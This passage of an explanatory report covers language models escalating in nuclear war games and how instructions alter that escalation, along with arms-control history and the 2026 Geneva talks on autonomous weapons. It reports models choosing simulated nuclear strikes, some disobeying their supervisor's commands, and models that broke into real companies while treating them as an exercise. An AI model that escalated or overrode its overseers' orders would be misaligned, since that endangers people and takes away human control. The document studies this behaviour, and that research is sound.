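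Nobody has yet established why the models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suspect the cause is the text the models were trained on. Scholars of nuclear strategy have written a great deal about threats and resolve and much less about how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed, and keep their doubts private.

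The design of the game may matter just as much. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, set two AI-run nuclear powers against each other in a border dispute. The models found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. The models could also write their own moves, while Payne's models had to pick from a list. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they could not tell which difference mattered. They proposed running one model a few hundred times to find out.

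Payne's records offer some support for their suspicion. He had told the models that one of the two leaders was unpredictable, and Gemini then described unpredictability as its strategy. In another game, Claude justified an early attack by pointing out that, according to the scenario, the opportunity might not come again. In both cases the model was partly doing what its instructions implied.

A fixed list of options can distort the results too. Jensen and colleagues repeated some prompts with "None of the above" as an extra choice, and the models chose it in 19 per cent of crisis answers and more than half of arms control answers. When they did, they most often proposed combining options or attaching conditions, as diplomats commonly do.

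Few researchers have compared how models and people play the same games. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Lamparth and colleagues, compared 107 national security experts with simulated players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Payne writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, while Jensen and colleagues say more cautiously that models can be more aggressive. The game had no nuclear options, and neither Payne's study nor the 2026 benchmark includes a human comparison. Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide evidence about models but very little about how people would fight a nuclear war.

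Human players know that nobody will die, which may make them bolder than in a real crisis. It is less clear whether this applies to language models. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences, and a model advising a real government would receive similar text. The Claude models that broke into real companies in 2026 treated the real systems as part of an exercise. If a model cannot reliably tell an exercise from reality, war games may predict its behaviour in a crisis better than they predict a person's.

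### What instructions can change

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue that calls to restrict these models in national security are premature because simple measures can reduce escalation. They repeated the calm-world game from 2024 with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They tested changing its temperature, which controls how random its answers are, and adding fewer than 50 words to its instructions, and ran each version ten times.

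| Change | Reduction in average escalation score |
|---|---|
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| A short summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| A request to consider how to avoid unwanted responses | 28% |
| A request to consider ways to de-escalate | 57% |

The request to consider de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks, though these were already rare. This is encouraging for such a small effort. But escalation increased over the 14 days in every version, and the researchers did not measure whether the countries achieved anything else. A model could reduce its escalation score by giving in to every demand, which a government would not accept. Lower temperature also has a drawback, because a model that always makes the same choice will also repeat its mistakes.

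Instructions can also make models more aggressive. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), a game about sovereignty over Greenland, eight models escalated in 10.7 per cent of cases under neutral instructions and 28.6 per cent when the scenario emphasised coercion, and the rate rose for every model. In the nuclear benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic strike raised the share of nuclear options significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points, and barely changed it for the other five.

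A direct order may not restrain a model either. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2025 study in which Xu and colleagues tested 12 models newer than those in the 2024 game. Some disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched simulated nuclear strikes, and models that reasoned longer did no better.

Successive generations of models have escalated unpredictably. In 2024, some scores rose by more than half in a single turn, and the models in the 2026 benchmark often contradicted themselves when they answered the same question again. Models have also remained willing to escalate, but how willing they are varies so much with goals, deadlines and wording that no single percentage describes a model. The effect of nationality has differed between tests. Elbaum and Panter report that in an earlier test by Jensen and others, models were most aggressive when they represented the United States or Britain,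 whereas in 2026 they chose nuclear options least often for the United States. The two tests used different questions, so the difference may not reflect a change in the models. No comparable public test covers the models released in autumn 2026.

### An adviser and a weapon

These results barely apply to the software inside a drone. A program that sorts camera images into tanks and lorries does not assess whether an attack would start a war, and it cannot process a sentence about de-escalation. People have to restrain such a weapon by setting limits before launch.

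Language models are more likely to affect escalation through the advice they give. Elbaum and Panter imagine an officer at an American headquarters in Europe who gives a model reports of Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. If the model suggests a nuclear threat, the officer can delete it, but it may still make the other aggressive options look moderate. An officer short of time may also pass on the whole list. None of the tests measured how often people follow such advice, which matters as much as the advice itself.

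The officer's system would also differ from the ones in these tests. It would have its own instructions, documents and tools, and Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each such system separately. An army could ask the system every important question several times, with the options in a different order, and treat inconsistent answers as a reason to ignore them. It should also test the system with a firm objective and a deadline, because the models that seemed cautious without them changed their behaviour most when they were added.

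## Rules for unattended weapons, from sea mines to the 2026 Geneva talks

Navies had to set limits on unattended weapons long before drones used software. A sea mine explodes with no operator present, no matter what sets it off, and can stay dangerous for years after the war ends.

### Sea mines and the 1907 rules

Mines sank battleships on both sides of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. Many other mines broke loose and drifted. Neutral China told the 1907 Hague peace conference that they had killed 500 to 600 of its people.

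The conference adopted a convention that limited how long and where mines could be dangerous, and what they could be used for. A drifting mine had to become harmless within an hour of leaving its owners' control, and an anchored mine as soon as it broke from its mooring. The convention also forbade navies to mine an enemy's coast solely to stop merchant ships.

The rules worked poorly in the world wars. The convention applied only if every country at war had joined it, and Russia had not, so it technically bound nobody in the First World War. The two sides laid more than 200,000 mines, and some that broke loose washed up, still live, on beaches in the neutral Netherlands. In 1939 Germany began using magnetic mines, which explode when a steel hull passes nearby. The convention covered only mines that explode on contact, so the new type arguably fell outside it.

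The limit on purpose was the easiest to evade, because a navy could always claim that it also hoped to hit a warship. In 1945 American bombers laid about 12,000 mines around Japan in a campaign called Operation Starvation.

The design rules may still have saved lives, but nobody can count the ships that passed a loose mine unharmed because its safety switch had worked.

Mines have also caused escalation. On 14 April 1988 the American frigate Samuel B. Roberts hit one in the Persian Gulf, and the explosion hurt ten sailors. Divers found more mines nearby, with serial numbers that matched mines the US Navy had seized from an Iranian ship the year before. Washington blamed Iran, although nobody had aimed the mine at that frigate. Four days after the explosion, American forces attacked two Iranian oil platforms and sank or crippled several Iranian ships. In 2003, however, the International Court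 of Justice called the evidence against Iran "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

### Landmines and the limits of a ban

Governments have tried both design rules and a complete ban for landmines. The design rules date from 1996 and are part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons. They cover anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter. At least 90 per cent of these mines must self-destruct within 30 days. A backup, such as a battery that runs down, must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

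If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may still be live after a month, but at most 10 after four months. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can fail at most 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). A dying battery makes a good backup because it needs no signal or working software.

The 1997 Ottawa treaty went further and banned anti-personnel mines. More than 160 countries joined, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Recorded casualties from mines and other abandoned explosives fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, though they have since risen with new wars. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

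In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty, and all five had left by February 2026. ThePrint, an Indian news site, attributes these withdrawals to Russian threats. Ukraine could not leave the same way, because a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends. It instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, a step the treaty does not provide for.

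The ban therefore lost members next to a country that had never accepted it, where they most expected to need the weapon. But the five gave the required six months' notice, and most members stayed. The five also still belong to the 1996 protocol, so any mines they scatter must self-destruct. Countries under threat may keep following a rule that still lets them use a weapon, even when they leave a ban on it.

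A ban on autonomous drones would probably be harder to maintain than the ban on landmines. Many of the countries that gave up landmines had little use for them, but any army at war has a reason to want drones that can keep working when jamming cuts them off from their operators.

### Limits that work without a radio link

The limits that diplomats in Geneva have drafted for autonomous weapons resemble those for mines. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by government experts who meet under the CCW, suggests restricting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own. It also suggests that states should be able to deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" that it should destroy or disable itself. That wording would let a state field a weapon nobody can deactivate, as long as the weapon destroys or disables itself.

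Jamming affects these limits very differently:

| Limit | Failure it addresses | What happens under jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Target type | An attack on the wrong kind of object | The limit still works, but nobody can correct a mistaken identification |
| Area | A drone that drifts or that an enemy diverts across a border | The limit is only as good as the drone's navigation |
| Duration | An attack based on old information | The limit still works, because it needs only a clock |
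| Number of attacks | A fault that repeats until the ammunition runs out | A limit for each drone still works, but a shared limit for a swarm fails if the drones cannot exchange their counts |
| Self-deactivation | A lost weapon that stays dangerous | It still works if it relies on a timer or a battery |
| Recall | A ceasefire, or a mistake somebody notices after launch | It fails unless the order gets through |

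An area limit needs a safety margin. Suppose a drone without satellite navigation misjudges its position by up to 5 per cent of the distance it has flown. After 200 kilometres it could be 10 kilometres off, so its owners should set the programmed boundary at least that far inside the real one. If a drone does use satellite navigation, no fixed margin protects against false signals.

The value of a time limit depends on how fast conditions change. If there is a 2 per cent chance each hour that civilians will move into an empty area, the chance that it is still empty is 98 per cent after one hour, 62 per cent after a day and practically zero after a month. A weapon that waits for weeks, as a mine does, therefore needs a target profile that civilians are very unlikely to match.

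The ability to recall a weapon is the hardest limit to preserve, and the only one that lets people act on what they learn after launch. An army must decide in advance whether a drone that loses its link should continue its attack or abort. Suppose the enemy jams 60 of 100 drones, and commanders would want to cancel 2 per cent of attacks after launch. Letting the jammed drones continue would result in about one unwanted attack, while having them abort would lose about 59 attacks the army wanted. An army at war will usually prefer to let them continue, which is reportedly how Ukraine's "Terminator" mode works.

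The balance changes in a standoff before any fighting, when commanders might want to cancel half of the attacks. Drones that carried on would then make about 30 unwanted attacks, any of which could start a war. An army could reasonably set its drones to abandon attacks during a crisis and require a senior officer's order to change that setting.

A better radio would also help. Live video needs millions of bits a second, but a recall order needs only a few dozen in total. A transmitter can repeat such a short message many times across many frequencies, making the order much harder to jam. The drone could listen for the order one last time before it descends behind hills and loses the signal.

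### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

A weapon with good limits may still collide with a rival's ship or fire by mistake. In May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea accord. It barred their crews from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at each other's ships, and required them to signal their manoeuvres. Officers from both navies met every year to review recent incidents. Serious incidents became rarer, and the meetings continued even after a Soviet pilot shot down a South Korean airliner in 1983.

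Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in a 2021 report for CNAS. Countries would agree on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near one another. They could also mark these vehicles as autonomous and keep them out of certain areas.

Such an agreement would fill a gap in the 1972 accord, which defines aircraft as manned and requires a warship to have a crew under naval discipline, and so does not cover uncrewed vehicles. In 2016 Chinese sailors seized an American underwater drone off the Philippines and returned it five days later. In 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators had to bring it down in the water. Neither incident led to fighting, but either might have if the drones had been armed and set to defend themselves.

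The 1972 accord suited its purpose because each navy could see whether the other was complying. An agreement on autonomous vessels would have the same advantage, since an observer can measure how close a boat comes without reading its code. It would also leave both sides free to build any vessels they liked, which would make it easier to accept than a ban.

Officers can interpret a rule about caution, but programmers have to turn it into distances and speeds. If an autonomous boat always turned away at 500 metres, an enemy who learned this could herd it wherever he liked. Marking a boat as autonomous would also show that attacking it would kill nobody on board. Lin-Greenberg's war games suggest that this could make attacks more likely as well as less dangerous.

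An agreement of this kind depends on both sides wanting to avoid a fight. It is of no use to Russia and Ukraine, which are already at war, but it might be useful to two rivals patrolling the same strait in peacetime.

### Checking what the software does

Limits on a weapon's software are much harder to verify than limits on its hardware. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. The treaty banned one Soviet missile but allowed another that looked identical, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Researchers can partly reconstruct how a neural network reaches its results, but their methods are not yet reliable enough to settle a dispute between governments.

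Even a perfect inspection would soon be out of date. An army could show inspectors a drone that needs human approval for each attack, then load different software after they left. Inspectors can more easily check physical limits, such as a small fuel tank or a single warhead.

Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for arms control on military AI. They suggest starting with confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation rather than agreed limits. Horowitz and Scharre's incidents agreement is one example.

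Another approach is to check, after an attack, what the weapon did. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favour a ban, proposed that armies keep a record of every attack and protect it with a cryptographic hash. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single pixel of a video changes the string completely. A government would hand over only the string after each attack, so it would give away no secrets. If somebody later disputed the attack, the government would release the record, and inspectors would recompute the string. A match would mean that nobody had altered the record since the government handed over the string.

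The method would not show whether a government had registered every attack, or whether a record was accurate when it was registered. It would also work poorly for a jammed drone that explodes on its target, because the explosion would usually destroy the video before anyone could copy it. For such weapons, the army could register the software and mission settings before launch. Investigators could then establish at least what the army had authorised.

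### What states removed in September 2026

Talks on these weapons under the CCW began with informal meetings in 2014, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 governments asked the expert group to agree on "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries were ready to negotiate from the draft in September 2025, and that the number had risen to more than 70 a year later.

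The group adopted its final report in early September 2026. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) describes it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. The report's definition was an achievement, since governments had disagreed about one for over a decade.

*US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) summarises a Washington Post report that American and Russian diplomats rewrote much of the agreement in the last 15 hours of the talks. They removed a requirement for the weapons to work in a "predictable and reliable" way. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a summary by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that they also removed passages on ethics and on human review of targets that AI had identified. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up.

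The Post relied on documents and three unnamed people, but diplomats said similar things openly at a meeting a week later. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute, according to the United Nations transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

Two of the items France listed as missing directly concern mission creep. The December draft would have had states ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention, for example by learning during the attack. It would also have had them review any major modification to an existing weapon.

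The American delegate said the group had needed more time to agree on when to review modifications. That is a weak reason to omit the subject, because the Pentagon's own policy, Directive 3000.09, already requires such reviews.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The 128 members of the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. They act by consensus, so any one member can block a decision. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counts a majority in favour, though Jurist, a legal news service, notes that the campaign's count includes countries that were only open to negotiating. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group seeking a binding protocol.

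Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed during the week:

| When | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
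| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force undecided |
| Saturday, 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions |

Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions allowing him to accept any kind of negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary rules, according to Jurist. Løvold, who wants a treaty, calls the outcome a setback. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome "a significant step forward". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) quotes both the ministry and a much gloomier Swiss news report.

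The ministry has a point, because the experts now have to draft an instrument, after previously being asked to find elements for one. But the text contains no commitment to ban anything. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

The experts will meet in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend either a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Any member can block the recommendation. If all members agreed on a protocol at the end of 2028, it would take effect six months after 20 countries had accepted it, so it would be unlikely to bind any country before 2029. If drones keep changing as fast as they have in the war in Ukraine, they will have gone through several generations by then.

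Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did with landmines after the CCW agreed only on limited rules in 1996. A treaty without Russia and the United States would still discourage other countries from buying the weapons and might embarrass companies that make them, but it would do little about the drones now flying over Ukraine. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving the talks, because it thought competing forums would deepen the divisions.

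### The arguments for and against binding rules

The ICRC mainly argues that people who use these weapons give up knowledge the law expects them to have. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), it warns that users "likely will not know who or what will be struck". It therefore wants two rules that go beyond existing law, set out in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

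One proposed rule would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The law protects soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a machine could reliably recognise them. It also fears that such weapons would spread to police forces and armed groups. The test near Bakhmut that Kokhanovskyy described, in which drones were to kill everything they saw, would clearly have broken this rule.

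The other would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that briefly carries soldiers and then returns to its ordinary route. The bus is a lawful target only while it carries them, but a drone with an old target list could still attack it afterwards. Earlier drafts included this restriction, but it had disappeared by the summer of 2026.

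Russia replied in September that existing law covers these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians and that each state should choose its own form of human control. India warned against stigmatising new technology and said that countries face different security threats. The American delegation wanted to work out in more detail how existing law applies and to have governments share their practices voluntarily.

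Russia is right that existing law applies, and supporters of common rules agree. The two sides dispute whether general duties, such as distinguishing soldiers from civilians, are specific enough for an engineer to know what to build. Austria argued that without common rules, each country will interpret those duties in its own way. That seems likely, because Ukraine says a person must verify every target but has tested drones that choose their own targets.

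The landmine withdrawals give the opponents a stronger argument, because a country that expects an invasion will hesitate to give up a weapon its enemy keeps. This counts heavily against a complete ban, but much less against time limits and self-deactivation, which place little burden on an army. The ICRC's rule on military objects would still allow drones to hunt tanks and artillery.

Neither side's proposals deal directly with escalation, because they come from the laws of war, whose main aim here is to protect civilians. The ICRC's second rule could even increase the danger in a crisis. Radars, missiles and warships are military by nature, and Barry Posen thought an attack on them might convince a nuclear power that a first strike had begun. A drone that sank a warship during a standoff could comply with every target restriction in the draft. States would need a separate rule for that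 situation, such as one keeping autonomous weapons away from a rival's forces until fighting has begun.

### Who answers for a jammed drone's attack

If jamming cuts a drone's link and it kills civilians, it may be hard to convict anyone. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, explains that international criminal law generally requires intent connected to a specific attack. The commander chose a category of target and an area, but had no part in what happened after the jamming began. The September report covers human control before and during the use of a weapon, but under jamming only the decisions before launch matter. The report also assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the weapons.

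The opposing view is that whoever launches the weapon remains responsible for what it does. Commanders must take precautions before an attack, and should take more before launching a drone they cannot recall. This view works well when the danger was obvious. In the invented example from the discussion of Ukraine, more than half of the vehicles a drone identified as tanks were civilian. A commander who knew that figure and launched anyway could hardly call the deaths unforeseeable. The view works badly when the drone fails in a way no test had revealed.

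Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, since the operators had selected a type of target rather than particular victims. But if Ukrainian officials are right that Russia was aiming at petrol stations, people had chosen to attack a civilian site, and a court could start with that decision. A harder case would be a drone that was sent to attack military lorries but attacked a school bus.

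A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would make a government pay for the damage even if no one could prove what a drone's software had registered. But Albania took more than 40 years to settle the debt, and a court can hear such a case only if both governments accept its authority.

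Companies are harder to hold liable because they do not choose where an army sends its drones. But they know how the software performed in tests, so a law could hold them liable for hiding a known fault or overstating the drones' accuracy. Commanders would remain responsible for where and when they used the drones.
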